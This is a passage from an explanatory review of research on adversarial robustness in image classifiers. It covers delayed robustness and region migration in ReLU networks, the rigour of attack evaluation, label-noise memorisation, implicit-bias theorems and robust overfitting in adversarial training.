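In one MNIST experiment, Humayun and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by eight, which is known to delay generalisation. Test accuracy and robustness both rose late. Robustness rose in repeated bursts, so comparing only two checkpoints from such a run could misrepresent the trend.

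### Linear pieces and local complexity

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The network thus divides the space of possible images into a vast number of pieces and is linear on each. The edges between pieces lie where some unit's sum is exactly zero. Most of these edges are unrelated to the decision boundary, since crossing one changes the slope of the logits but usually not the predicted class.

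Local complexity is an estimate of how many edges pass close to an image. Humayun and colleagues usually calculated it as follows.

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another, and move the image by an L2 distance of 0.005 forwards and backwards along each. This gives 50 nearby points.
2. Feed the points into the first layer and count the units whose sum is positive at some points and negative at others. The edge belonging to each of these units must pass between the points.
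3. Pass the layer's outputs for all 50 points to the next layer, count again, and add up the counts for all layers.

Suppose a unit's sum is 0.02 at the image. If moving along one of the directions changes the sum at a rate of 6, the sum ranges from −0.01 to 0.05 across the neighbourhood, so it crosses zero and the unit counts. At a rate of 2, the sum ranges only from 0.01 to 0.03, so it stays positive and the unit doesn't count.

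The method is approximate because each layer distorts the small neighbourhood before the next layer receives it. On a small MNIST network, the estimate and an exact count of the pieces changed in similar ways over training.

Local complexity typically fell at the start of training, rose until the network had fitted its training images, and fell again much later. The second fall always came before the rise in robustness. This fall happened around training images, test images and randomly chosen points, which raised the question of where the edges had gone.

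Humayun and colleagues drew the exact pieces on two-dimensional slices through the space of MNIST images. The edges of the pieces had gathered around the decision boundary and left larger pieces around the training images, a movement they call region migration. Late in one run, two windows along the boundary contained about 88,000 and 123,000 pieces, while two windows of the same area further away contained about 32,000 and 33,000.

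### From fewer edges to more robustness

The claim that region migration makes the network robust is inferred from the timing of changes in the measured accuracies, edge counts and two-dimensional slices. There are reasons to doubt that migration alone could make the network robust.

An image can sit inside a large linear piece of the network and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, because thousands of small changes add up along a constant slope. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a logit gap of 10 and lies inside a piece large enough to hold every perturbation up to 8/255. If the gap changes at an average rate of 0.2 per pixel value, an attacker can lower it by 0.2 × 3,072 × 8/255, or about 19, and change the prediction. If the average rate is 0.05, the attacker can lower it by only about 5, and the image is safe. Local complexity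 would be zero in both cases, but the image is safe only when the slope is small enough compared with the gap.

The neighbourhood used to measure local complexity is also very small. Changing every pixel value by 0.03 moves a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than 300 times as far as the points in that neighbourhood. Those points lie along 25 random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, whereas an attacker picks the most damaging direction. An image could therefore have no edges within 0.005 and still be close to the decision boundary on the scale of an attack.

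*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) derives a bound relating local complexity to total variation, which reflects how steep the network's function is on average across the data. In the paper's experiment, both quantities fell during the zero-error phase while robustness rose. According to the paper, the bound may not fully explain how the two quantities move together during training.

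The paper also notes that small gradients make adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find, but that alone would be gradient masking, not robustness. Small gradients are good evidence of robustness only when the logit gap hasn't shrunk with them and they stay small out to the edge of the perturbation radius. Region migration makes the second condition doubtful, because Humayun and colleagues found the steepest pieces around the decision boundary.

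Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, found other signs that networks become less sensitive to changes in their inputs late in training. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to the training inputs and measured how much the network's outputs changed. On MNIST and modular addition, the outputs changed less after training accuracy reached 100%. But resisting random noise is far easier than resisting an attack, as Su and colleagues found with their collapsed networks.

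Tan and Huang also explain the change differently. They prove that, in a network that fits its training data perfectly under squared error, the average squared slope at the training images is limited by the squared size of the weights multiplied by the sharpness of the loss. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upwards when the weights change. The size of the weights and the sharpness both fell in their experiments, so the limit fell too. Shrinking weights can't explain every case of delayed robustness, since Humayun and colleagues saw it on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory of why local complexity falls a second time, or why it falls so late.

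### What changes the timing

Humayun and colleagues varied the network, the data and the training method to see what brought the effect forward or held it back.

| Change | Network and data | Effect on delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 units | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
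| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalisation added | ResNet and small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

The entries for width, depth and weight decay on MNIST rest on curves that mainly show local complexity, so the timing of robustness is partly inferred. The "earlier" entry for the larger batch is measured in steps. Each of those steps uses eight times as many images, so robustness came earlier in epochs only if it began in fewer than an eighth as many steps.

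The results with random labels fit the proposed mechanism well. A network can only memorise random labels image by image, which takes many edges close to the training data. The more images it had to memorise, the longer local complexity kept rising before it fell.

Weight decay delayed the effect on MNIST, but in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, some amounts made region migration happen earlier and others made it happen later.

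### Why batch normalisation matters

Batch normalisation has the largest effect in the table, and most modern convolutional networks use it. It takes each unit's sum, subtracts the average of that unit's sums over the current batch of images, and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction moves the unit's edge to where its sum equals the batch average.

Subtracting the average puts the edge as close as possible to the images, as measured by average squared distance. If a unit's sums for three images are 4, 5 and 9 and its weights have length 1, an edge at zero is at an average squared distance of 40.7 from the images. Subtracting the average moves the edge to 6 and reduces that distance to 4.7. Humayun and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that batch normalisation minimises this distance in every layer. The network can partly undo the effect because batch normalisation also includes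 a learned shift.

With batch normalisation added, the small CIFAR-10 network had higher local complexity and weaker region migration, and robustness to PGD no longer appeared late in training. In a batch-normalised ResNet trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising.

Batch normalisation may harm robustness for other reasons too. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) found that it lowered robustness to small adversarial perturbations and noise by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) also reports that it lowers robustness. A batch-normalised network might therefore do worse under attack throughout training, whatever happens to its linear pieces.

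Papyan and colleagues used DeepFool to measure late gains in robustness in ResNets and DenseNets, which normally include batch normalisation. This suggests that batch normalisation doesn't always prevent improvement. But a greater distance to the decision boundary doesn't necessarily bring any accuracy against perturbations of radius 0.03 or more.

### Was the PGD attack strong enough?

The reported effect is suspiciously large. Even with adversarial training, the network of Mądry and colleagues had a wide gap between clean and robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255. If an ordinary network nearly closed this gap at a similar radius, it would have outperformed adversarial training without being trained on adversarial images.

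The CIFAR-10 networks also trained under conditions that favour gradient masking. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, and this gradient can round to zero once the logits are large. The logits had plenty of time to grow over 200,000 steps without weight decay. Two of the effects in the table fit gradient masking as well as they fit region migration. Lee and Chandrakasan found more masking in wider networks, where delayed robustness also came earlier. They found less masking with weight decay, and on MNIST delayed robustness came later with weight decay.

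Masking doesn't explain everything, however. In Lee and Chandrakasan's tests, a network with batch normalisation had more false robustness to PGD than the same network without it, whereas Humayun and colleagues saw robustness disappear when they added batch normalisation. Masking is also less likely to affect the MNIST results, because that set-up used squared error, which pulls each score towards a fixed target and so doesn't push the logits to keep growing.

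Humayun and colleagues used AutoAttack in one experiment, on an MNIST network whose initial weights they had enlarged to delay generalisation. An appendix figure shows accuracy under AutoAttack rising during the delayed generalisation. This supports the effect on MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 result still depends on ten steps of PGD.

### A retest with AutoAttack

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack throughout to rule out gradient masking. They work at Cambridge and Oxford, and none of them co-wrote the original paper. They again trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with Adam and without weight decay or batch normalisation. They also trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They trained a very small one, ViT Tiny, on CIFAR-10 and a larger one, ViT Small,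 on Imagenette.

In all three networks, robust accuracy rose late in training while local complexity fell. The transformers used layer normalisation, which rescales values within each image rather than across a batch, but the effect still occurred. The harm from normalisation therefore seems specific to batch normalisation.

Fahradyan and colleagues used a weaker version of AutoAttack than the standard one. They allowed Square Attack 2,000 queries per image instead of 5,000, and gave the three gradient-based attacks ten steps each, with five restarts. So few steps can make a network look more robust than it is, as Lee and Chandrakasan found with a five-step attack. This matters less at a very small radius, because the network's scores are closer to linear over such a short distance. The attack also included a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, and Square Attack doesn't use gradients.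 Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the late rise in robustness.

The more serious limitation is the radius of 0.0025, measured on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Fahradyan and colleagues allowed changes of only about two thirds that size. An attacker who saved a perturbed image in such a file would either lose the perturbation or have to make it larger. Testing at this radius can still detect movement of the decision boundary, but the changes are far smaller than those a robust classifier is usually expected to withstand.

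Robustness was limited even at this radius. In a separate test, the trained ViT Tiny classified 71.88% of clean images correctly, but only 39.84% of its predictions, right or wrong, stayed the same under attack. Robust accuracy counts only correct predictions that don't change, so it was at most 39.84%, and the attack overturned more than two fifths of the network's correct answers. If this test used the same radius of 0.0025, robust accuracy at the larger radius of 8/255 would also be at most 39.84%, and could well be zero.

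This result doesn't directly contradict the original one, since a vision transformer and a ResNet may behave differently. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that standard training generally ends with robust accuracy close to clean accuracy at a radius twelve times as large.

### Massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues also propose that massive activations cause region migration. Activations are the values passed between a network's layers, and in some networks a handful grow to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the rest. Researchers first noticed this in large language models. Fahradyan and colleagues found it in image classifiers too, with values of about 15,000 in the ResNet and 2,000 in ViT Small. Skip connections carry these massive activations from layer to layer.

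A massive activation can keep a unit from switching by moving its input far from the boundary between on and off. Suppose a unit has weights 0.6 and 0.8, no bias, and input activations 1 and −0.7. Its sum is 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04, so it is on, but lowering the second activation by 0.1 switches it off. If the first activation is 100 instead, the sum is 59.44, and the same change lowers it only to 59.36, so the unit stays on.

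Fahradyan and colleagues prove that, in a fully connected network with skip connections, a large enough activation keeps a whole neighbourhood of the image clear of edges. The activation must dominate every layer, and its weight in every unit must be large enough. The required size can grow quickly with depth, because each layer may stretch the neighbourhood. For example, if each layer can at most double distances, the neighbourhood may be up to 512 times its original width when it reaches the tenth layer. The proof doesn't cover attention or normalisation layers, which vision transformers use. It also guarantees only that the network is linear around the image, and the example with a logit gap of 10 showed that this isn't enough to make the image safe.

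To test for cause and effect, the researchers set the largest activations in the trained networks to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen activations. These are the results for ViT Tiny.

| Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| Four largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
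| Four at random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |

Removing the largest activations moved edges back towards the images and made predictions easier to change. The percentages appear to come from a sample of 128 images. If so, the number of unchanged predictions fell from 51 to 28, a drop too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the returning edges caused the loss of robustness. Clean accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points, so the intervention damaged the network in general, and a damaged network probably has smaller logit gaps, which make any prediction easier to change. Because of this damage, Fahradyan and colleagues tracked unchanged predictions instead of robust accuracy, but smaller gaps would affect that measure too.

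The random comparison doesn't help much either. Most activations are small, so setting four of them to zero hardly alters the network. A better comparison would be to disturb ordinary activations until clean accuracy also fell to about 59%, then check whether as many predictions changed under attack.

### Robustness that fell with longer training

*GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the original group, found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10. The group trained a convolutional network with eight layers of weights for 36,000 steps and tested it with AutoAttack at 4/255, half the usual radius. With weight decay as the only regularisation, the network became less robust as training continued.

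That radius is about half the smallest one in the 2024 experiments, so the task should have been easier. But Walker and colleagues also used a different set-up, with squared error, a little weight decay, and only 1,024 training images. The 2024 results suggest that a small training set delays the effect and that weight decay can too, so robustness might have risen later. Their 36,000 steps already amounted to 9,000 epochs, though, and few people would train a classifier for longer.

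Their explanation relies more on the slope of the network's scores than on the number of edges. Suppose that, near an image x, every logit depends on one weighted sum of the pixels, v·x, and the answer can change only if that sum becomes negative. The smallest L2 perturbation that could change the answer then has length v·x / ‖v‖, the same distance formula that DeepFool uses. For a given image, this length is greatest when v points in the same direction as x. Walker and colleagues therefore expect a network to be robust when its slopes align with its images, and they prove that training aligns them if something keeps the slopes from growing.

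Standard training doesn't keep the slopes at the training images from growing, even with weight decay. When the researchers penalized those slopes directly, the slopes lined up better and robustness to AutoAttack improved. This suggests that a late gain in robustness depends on how training controls the slopes, and that extra steps alone may not produce one.

Results at 8/255 don't settle whether robustness appears late. The long-trained ResNets that Gomes and Su's group attacked had essentially no accuracy left under PGD, but ResNets normally include batch normalisation, which Humayun and colleagues found to prevent or greatly delay the effect. A more decisive test would be to train the ResNet used by Humayun and colleagues, without batch normalisation, for the full 200,000 steps and attack it with AutoAttack on its standard settings, at 8/255 and at several smaller radii.

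## When does a closer fit to the training set make a classifier easier to attack?

Studies, most of them mathematical, have found that under standard training a closer fit to the training images can make a classifier easier to fool, for two reasons. Some training images are mislabeled, and a network that learns those labels gives wrong answers on inputs close to images it would otherwise get right. Gradient descent may also settle on a network that is easy to fool, even when every label is correct and a more robust network would fit the data equally well. Deniz and colleagues argued instead that a closer fit should make a classifier harder to fool.

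### What a memorised mistake does to nearby images

Large networks can memorise many wrong labels and still do well on new images, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, argued that overfitting may make a network less robust to attack even when its accuracy on clean images stays high.

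Suppose every image is a point on a line from 0 to 10, with images spread evenly along it, and the right answer is "cat" everywhere. The training set has 1,000 images, but ten of them, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, are labelled "dog". A classifier that fits every training label has to answer "dog" at those ten points. If it answers "cat" everywhere else, its clean accuracy is 100%, because a new image almost never falls exactly on one of the ten. But an attacker who can move an image by up to 0.1 can make the classifier answer "dog" for any image within 0.1 of a mislabelled one. Those images fill ten stretches of length 0.2, a fifth of the line.

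| Training images | Mislabelled images | Robust accuracy, radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10, all memorised | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 20, all memorised | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 20, none memorised | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the training set makes the classifier less robust, because the number of mislabelled points doubles while their share stays at 1%. A checkpoint that had not yet learned the wrong labels would have a training error of 1% and be perfectly robust.

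Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that 90% of all images fall into 100 small balls in pixel space, with an equal share in each, and that all images in a ball have the same true class. If 1% of labels are wrong, a training set of about 84,000 images has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled image in every ball. If it does, an attacker who can move an image by up to 2ρ, the maximum distance between two points in a ball of radius ρ, can turn any image in these balls into a mislabelled training image. Any classifier that fits the training set perfectly then has a robust accuracy of at most 10%.

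### Experiments with wrong labels

To isolate the effect, Sanyal and colleagues built a dataset from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to the pixels of one or the other, then flipped some of the labels. They trained a network with four fully connected layers and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at an L-infinity radius of 64/255.

When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels, and it made few errors with or without an attack. At a variance of 0.5, it memorised them all, and its error rose on clean test images and rose more under attack. The effect was clearest at a variance of 0.3, where clean test error stayed very low but error under attack climbed rapidly as the network began to memorise wrong labels.

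In one training run on the same problem, the network classified the correctly labelled images well after 20 iterations but had not learned the wrong labels. By iteration 160 it had learned those too, and PGD found many more adversarial examples, most of them close to mislabelled images in the network's last-layer features. This is the reverse of what Deniz and colleagues reported. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because it would normally make the later checkpoint look more robust. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that early stopping can improve robustness by ending training before the network memorises the wrong labels.

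They also assigned random labels to part of the full MNIST training set and part of CIFAR-10, and trained a ResNet-18, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. Error under attack rose sharply with the share of random labels, while clean error grew much more slowly. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives approximate figures for the DenseNet, whose error under attack reached 80% at a radius of 0.004 with 10% label noise and at a radius of 0.001 with 70% noise. The first radius is about one brightness level in an ordinary image file, and the second is about a quarter of a level. These experiments vary the amount of noise rather than the length of training, so they show the harm from memorising wrong labels, not from training for longer.

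In another MNIST experiment, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the images. Standard training reached 100% accuracy on this training set. Adversarial training left 997 images misclassified, 994 of which had wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that robust training avoids memorising label noise. But if they used all 60,000 MNIST training images, roughly 8,100 labels would have been wrong, so even the adversarially trained network would have memorised most of them.

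### Random mistakes and human mistakes

The theorem assumes dense balls of images that all belong to one class, and CIFAR-10 may not have them. Paleka and Sanyal removed this assumption, but their version requires far more training images when the data fill a space with many dimensions. For MNIST at a radius of 0.2, they estimate that their version would require more than 10^784 images to guarantee the vulnerability that experiments had found with 50,000.

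They also proved that no theorem covering every possible classifier and dataset can do much better. A classifier could in principle be wrong only at the mislabelled points, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, those points can be so far apart that hardly any other image lies near one.

The DenseNet figures confirm that the theorem can't be the whole explanation. If the images varied in k independent ways, the theorem implies that an attacker with four times the radius would need only 1/4^k as much label noise. In the experiment, quadrupling the radius made up for cutting the noise to a seventh, which gives a k of about 1.4, far below the number of ways CIFAR-10 images vary.

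Paleka and Sanyal suspect that networks spread the effect of a wrong label further than they need to. In their example, images lie along a line in a plane. The classifier is wrong at only one point on the line, but it is also wrong across a wide strip just above the line. This barely lowers clean accuracy, because the images lie on the line, but an attacker can push many of them into the strip.

The kind of labelling mistake also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had labelled by majority vote, with error rates of about 9% and 40%. On both datasets, the human mistakes reduced robustness less than random mistakes at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People mostly mislabelled unusual images, which have few other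 images near them for an attacker to exploit.

Label noise is therefore a weak explanation for why ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the original dataset, but they accept that removing those labels would not make a network robust.

### Exact fits in linear regression

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved a related result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. A linear model with more weights than training examples can fit noisy data exactly, and they studied the exact fit with the smallest weights. Under conditions that make overfitting benign, and with enough noise, this model's ordinary error shrinks to zero as the training set grows, while its error under an L2 attack of any fixed radius grows without limit.

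An invented example shows how a model can fit its training set more closely and stay accurate on new examples, yet become easier to attack. Suppose that 100 training examples each have a target that is wrong by 1, and that each has a value of 0.1 on a different feature that is zero in nearly all other examples. The model can fit each wrong target by giving that example's feature a weight of 10. New examples rarely use these features, so predictions on them remain accurate. But an attacker who changes each of the 100 features by 0.001 shifts the prediction by 1 while moving the input an L2 distance of only 0.01.

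This harm disappears without noise. The fitted weights are then a projection of the true weights, so they can't be larger overall, and Hao and Zhang conclude that the model is robust if the true function is robust.

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, found a milder harm that remains with perfect data. They allowed only perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged, and divided the error in the fitted weights into two parts. Let P be the squared error along the direction of the true weights and O the squared error at right angles to it. At an L2 radius of ε, the expected squared error under attack is

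P + (1 + ε²)O + √(8ε²O(P + O)/π)

Suppose an exact fit has P = 0.25 and O = 0.25, and a small penalty on large weights changes these to 0.30 and 0.21. The ordinary error, P + O, rises from 0.50 to 0.51, but the error under attack at ε = 0.4 falls from 0.77 to 0.75 because the attacker exploits only O.

Such a penalty acts much like stopping gradient descent early, so here the last part of training lowers the ordinary error but raises the error under attack. Donhauser and colleagues report a similar benefit from early stopping for shallow networks trained on MNIST 1s and 3s, after removing doubtful images. Their theorem for classification covers only adversarial training.

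*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that some earlier results concern one kind of exact fit to the training data, and so don't rule out more robust ones. Such fits do exist in one setting, as Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) showed in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* by proving that adversarially trained linear classifiers can memorise wrong labels and still come close to the best possible accuracy, with and without moderate perturbations.

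### Robust networks that gradient descent doesn't reach

Lyu and Li's margin theorem shows that, with long training, a deep network's weights approach a direction that satisfies the KKT conditions for the largest normalised margin. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that for some training sets, every such solution is easy to fool when the network is a two-layer ReLU network with two classes.

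The simplest example has d training images with d pixel values each. The images are at right angles to one another, each has length √d, and half belong to each class. Both networks below have one hidden unit for each training image x. The unit's weights point towards x, and its output counts in favour of x's class.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of each unit | 2x/d | x/d |
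| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Unit's sum on its own image | 1 | 1 |
| Unit's sum on any other image | −1 | 0 |
| L2 change needed to fool the network | √d/2 | 2√2 or less |
| The same for d = 3,072 | 27.7 | 2.8 or less |

Both networks give every image a score of 1 in favour of the correct class. The second does so with smaller weights, so it has the larger normalised margin. But in the second network, every image is exactly at the point where the units for all the other images switch on. With 3,072 pixel values, an attacker can raise the sums of the 1,536 opposing units by 0.0013 each, which lowers the score from 1 to −1. In the first network, the sums of those units start well below zero, so the same perturbation leaves the units off.

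The theorem extends this to images that are only nearly at right angles. If both classes are well represented among m training images, a single perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m) is enough to fool the trained network on all of them, however wide the network is. The attacker subtracts the perturbation from the images of one class and adds it to those of the other.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for new images. Their data form clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles, with each cluster in one of two classes. If the training set includes enough images from each cluster and the loss becomes small enough, the trained network classifies new images well. A perturbation much smaller than the distance between clusters can still fool it, although a robust two-layer network exists. Overfitting doesn't cause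 this weakness, because the network generalises well.

Both theorems compare the network at the end of training with a more robust network, not with an earlier checkpoint, which might have been even easier to fool. They therefore contradict the idea that a close fit is sufficient for robustness, but they don't show that robustness falls during training or that stopping at the validation peak would be safer.

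### Does CIFAR-10 meet the assumptions?

The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies only to training sets of at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) images, where d is the number of pixel values per image and p is the largest overlap, measured by inner product, between any two images. For images with 3,072 pixel values, the limit would be 1,024 even if no two images overlapped. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and many overlap heavily, such as two aeroplanes against blue skies. An extended version counts only the images with the smallest margin toward the limit, but their number is hard to know before training.

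The assumptions of Frei and colleagues allow a much larger training set but require tight clusters. With ten clusters whose centres are exactly at right angles, the pixel values within a cluster must have a standard deviation below about 0.017, on a scale where a typical pixel value at the centre is 1. Pictures of ships vary far more than that. Neither theorem covers convolutional layers or deeper networks.

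The effect may still occur where the proofs don't apply. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on up to d^1.5 random points, where d is the number of dimensions and ranged from 100 to 1,000, until the loss fell below 10^(−30). A single small perturbation still changed the answer on every point within 10% of the smallest margin, and in the larger training sets at least 92% of points fell in that range. However, the labels were also random, so the networks could only memorise them, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen with photographs.

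### Averaged features

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, trace the weakness to how hidden units combine features. They prove that gradient descent on clustered data makes each hidden unit respond to an average of several cluster centres instead of distinguishing between them. An attacker can then weaken all the averaged features at once.

Suppose there are k clusters, half in each class, whose centres are unit vectors at right angles to one another. An averaging classifier adds up an image's similarity to all the centres of one class and subtracts its similarity to those of the other. An image at any centre is 1/√k from this classifier's decision boundary, which is 0.5 for four clusters and 0.1 for 100. If the classifier instead assigned each image to the class of its nearest centre, the distance would be 0.71 for any number of clusters.

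Li and colleagues also found feature averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reported that more detailed labels can improve robustness. Sanyal and colleagues had seen a similar benefit on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into broader groups. They trained one ResNet-50 on the 100 classes and summed its logits within each group, and trained another directly on the groups. The network trained on the 100 classes made fewer errors at every attack radius they tested. Fitting the training set closely is therefore less harmful when the labels force the network to learn separate features.

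The network's design can also change the outcome. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) studied the same kind of clustered data as Frei and colleagues, but replaced the ReLU units with a polynomial version. They proved that the trained network then generalises well and is robust.

### Weight decay as an alternative

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, recommended limiting the size of the weights. They argued that weight decay appeared superior to adversarial training because it worked under a broader range of conditions and reduced every kind of generalisation error, whereas adversarial training tends to worsen a model's other vulnerabilities. They also combined the two methods in a small model that resisted several white-box attacks.

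The theory of linear regression supports them only in part. Donhauser and colleagues found a form of weight decay helpful, but Hao and Zhang proved that, under somewhat stricter conditions on noisy data, no strength of this penalty makes both the ordinary error and the error under attack small.

The results for neural networks are less encouraging. In the tests by Lee and Chandrakasan and by Walker and colleagues, weight decay gave no reliable protection under standard training. It has been more useful as an addition to adversarial training. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) uses it to counter robust overfitting, a late loss of robustness that often occurs in adversarial training. According to the paper, too strong a penalty makes the network fit its training data poorly.

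### Which conditions make a closer fit helpful or harmful?

A closer fit is most clearly harmful when the classifier learns wrong labels in regions of image space that contain many correctly labelled images. Learning unusual but correct labels has mixed effects. In another experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks on points inside circles of different sizes, with each circle belonging to one of two classes. With standard training, the networks classified even the smallest circles correctly, but their decision boundaries passed very close to many of them. Learning such rare cases raises clean accuracy if similar images appear in the test set, but it also creates new stretches of boundary that an attacker can reach.

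A closer fit is more likely to improve robustness when the labels are right and the network already classifies every training image correctly. Further training can then move the boundary away from the training images, as it does in a linear classifier. In a deep network, the benefit also depends on whether the larger margin comes from separate features or from many small contributions that an attacker can reverse together.

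Just after the validation peak, the training images that a network still gets wrong are mostly unusual or mislabelled, and fitting them moves the decision boundary closer to their neighbours. Robustness is therefore less likely to improve during this overfitting stage than once training error has reached zero. The LeNet networks trained by Deniz, Pedraza and their colleagues were in the overfitting stage for most of their 35 epochs.

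## What happens when the training images are themselves adversarial?

In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attack has just perturbed to fool it. Training for longer in this way usually makes the network easier to fool, though its clean accuracy often rises slightly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this loss of robustness "robust overfitting" in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Deniz, Pedraza and their colleagues claimed that longer standard training does the reverse, raising robustness and lowering clean accuracy.

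### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation δ of each training image x with label y:

minimise over θ: Σ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The sum is over the training images, and the maximum is over every perturbation within the radius ε. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. Each training step in Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiments went as follows.

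1. Take 128 training images and give each a random perturbation within 8/255.
2. Run ten steps of PGD against the current weights, with a step size of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The next step computes new perturbations, because the old ones were made for the weights before the update. With ten extra gradient calculations, this takes roughly ten times as much computation as standard training.

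For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst L-infinity perturbation of radius ε lowers the logit gap by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If that sum is 80, an attacker with a radius of 8/255 can lower every gap by about 2.5. An image with a gap of 3 is still classified correctly, with a gap of 0.5, but one with a gap of 2 drops to −0.5 and is misclassified. Doubling all the weights would turn −0.5 into −1 and raise the loss on that image. Standard training can lower the loss on any correctly classified image just by enlarging the weights, but if an attack can flip the image's classification, adversarial training has to change the direction of the weights until it no longer can.

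### Robustness that peaks halfway through

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide ResNet, training it for 200 epochs and dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network misclassified 43.2% of the test images under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. By the end of training, it misclassified 51.4%, although its error on attacked training images had kept falling.

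They found the same decline on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and radius | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L-infinity 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
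| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, L2 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, L2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 59.9% | 36.8% |

The ImageNet figures are the most dramatic but the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training two published networks instead of training from scratch, and the results varied widely from epoch to epoch. In the L-infinity run, the final robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost nine points. The paper also gives the L2 radius as 76/255 in one place and 128/255 in another.

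Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation here too, and later experiments with AutoAttack found a drop of similar size.

The learning rate affects when the decline starts. When Rice and colleagues lowered it gradually, robustness still peaked and then fell under most schedules, though more smoothly. None of these schedules reached as high a peak as the one with sudden cuts. Wider networks were generally more robust at both their best and final checkpoints, but at every width the final checkpoint was much less robust than the best one.

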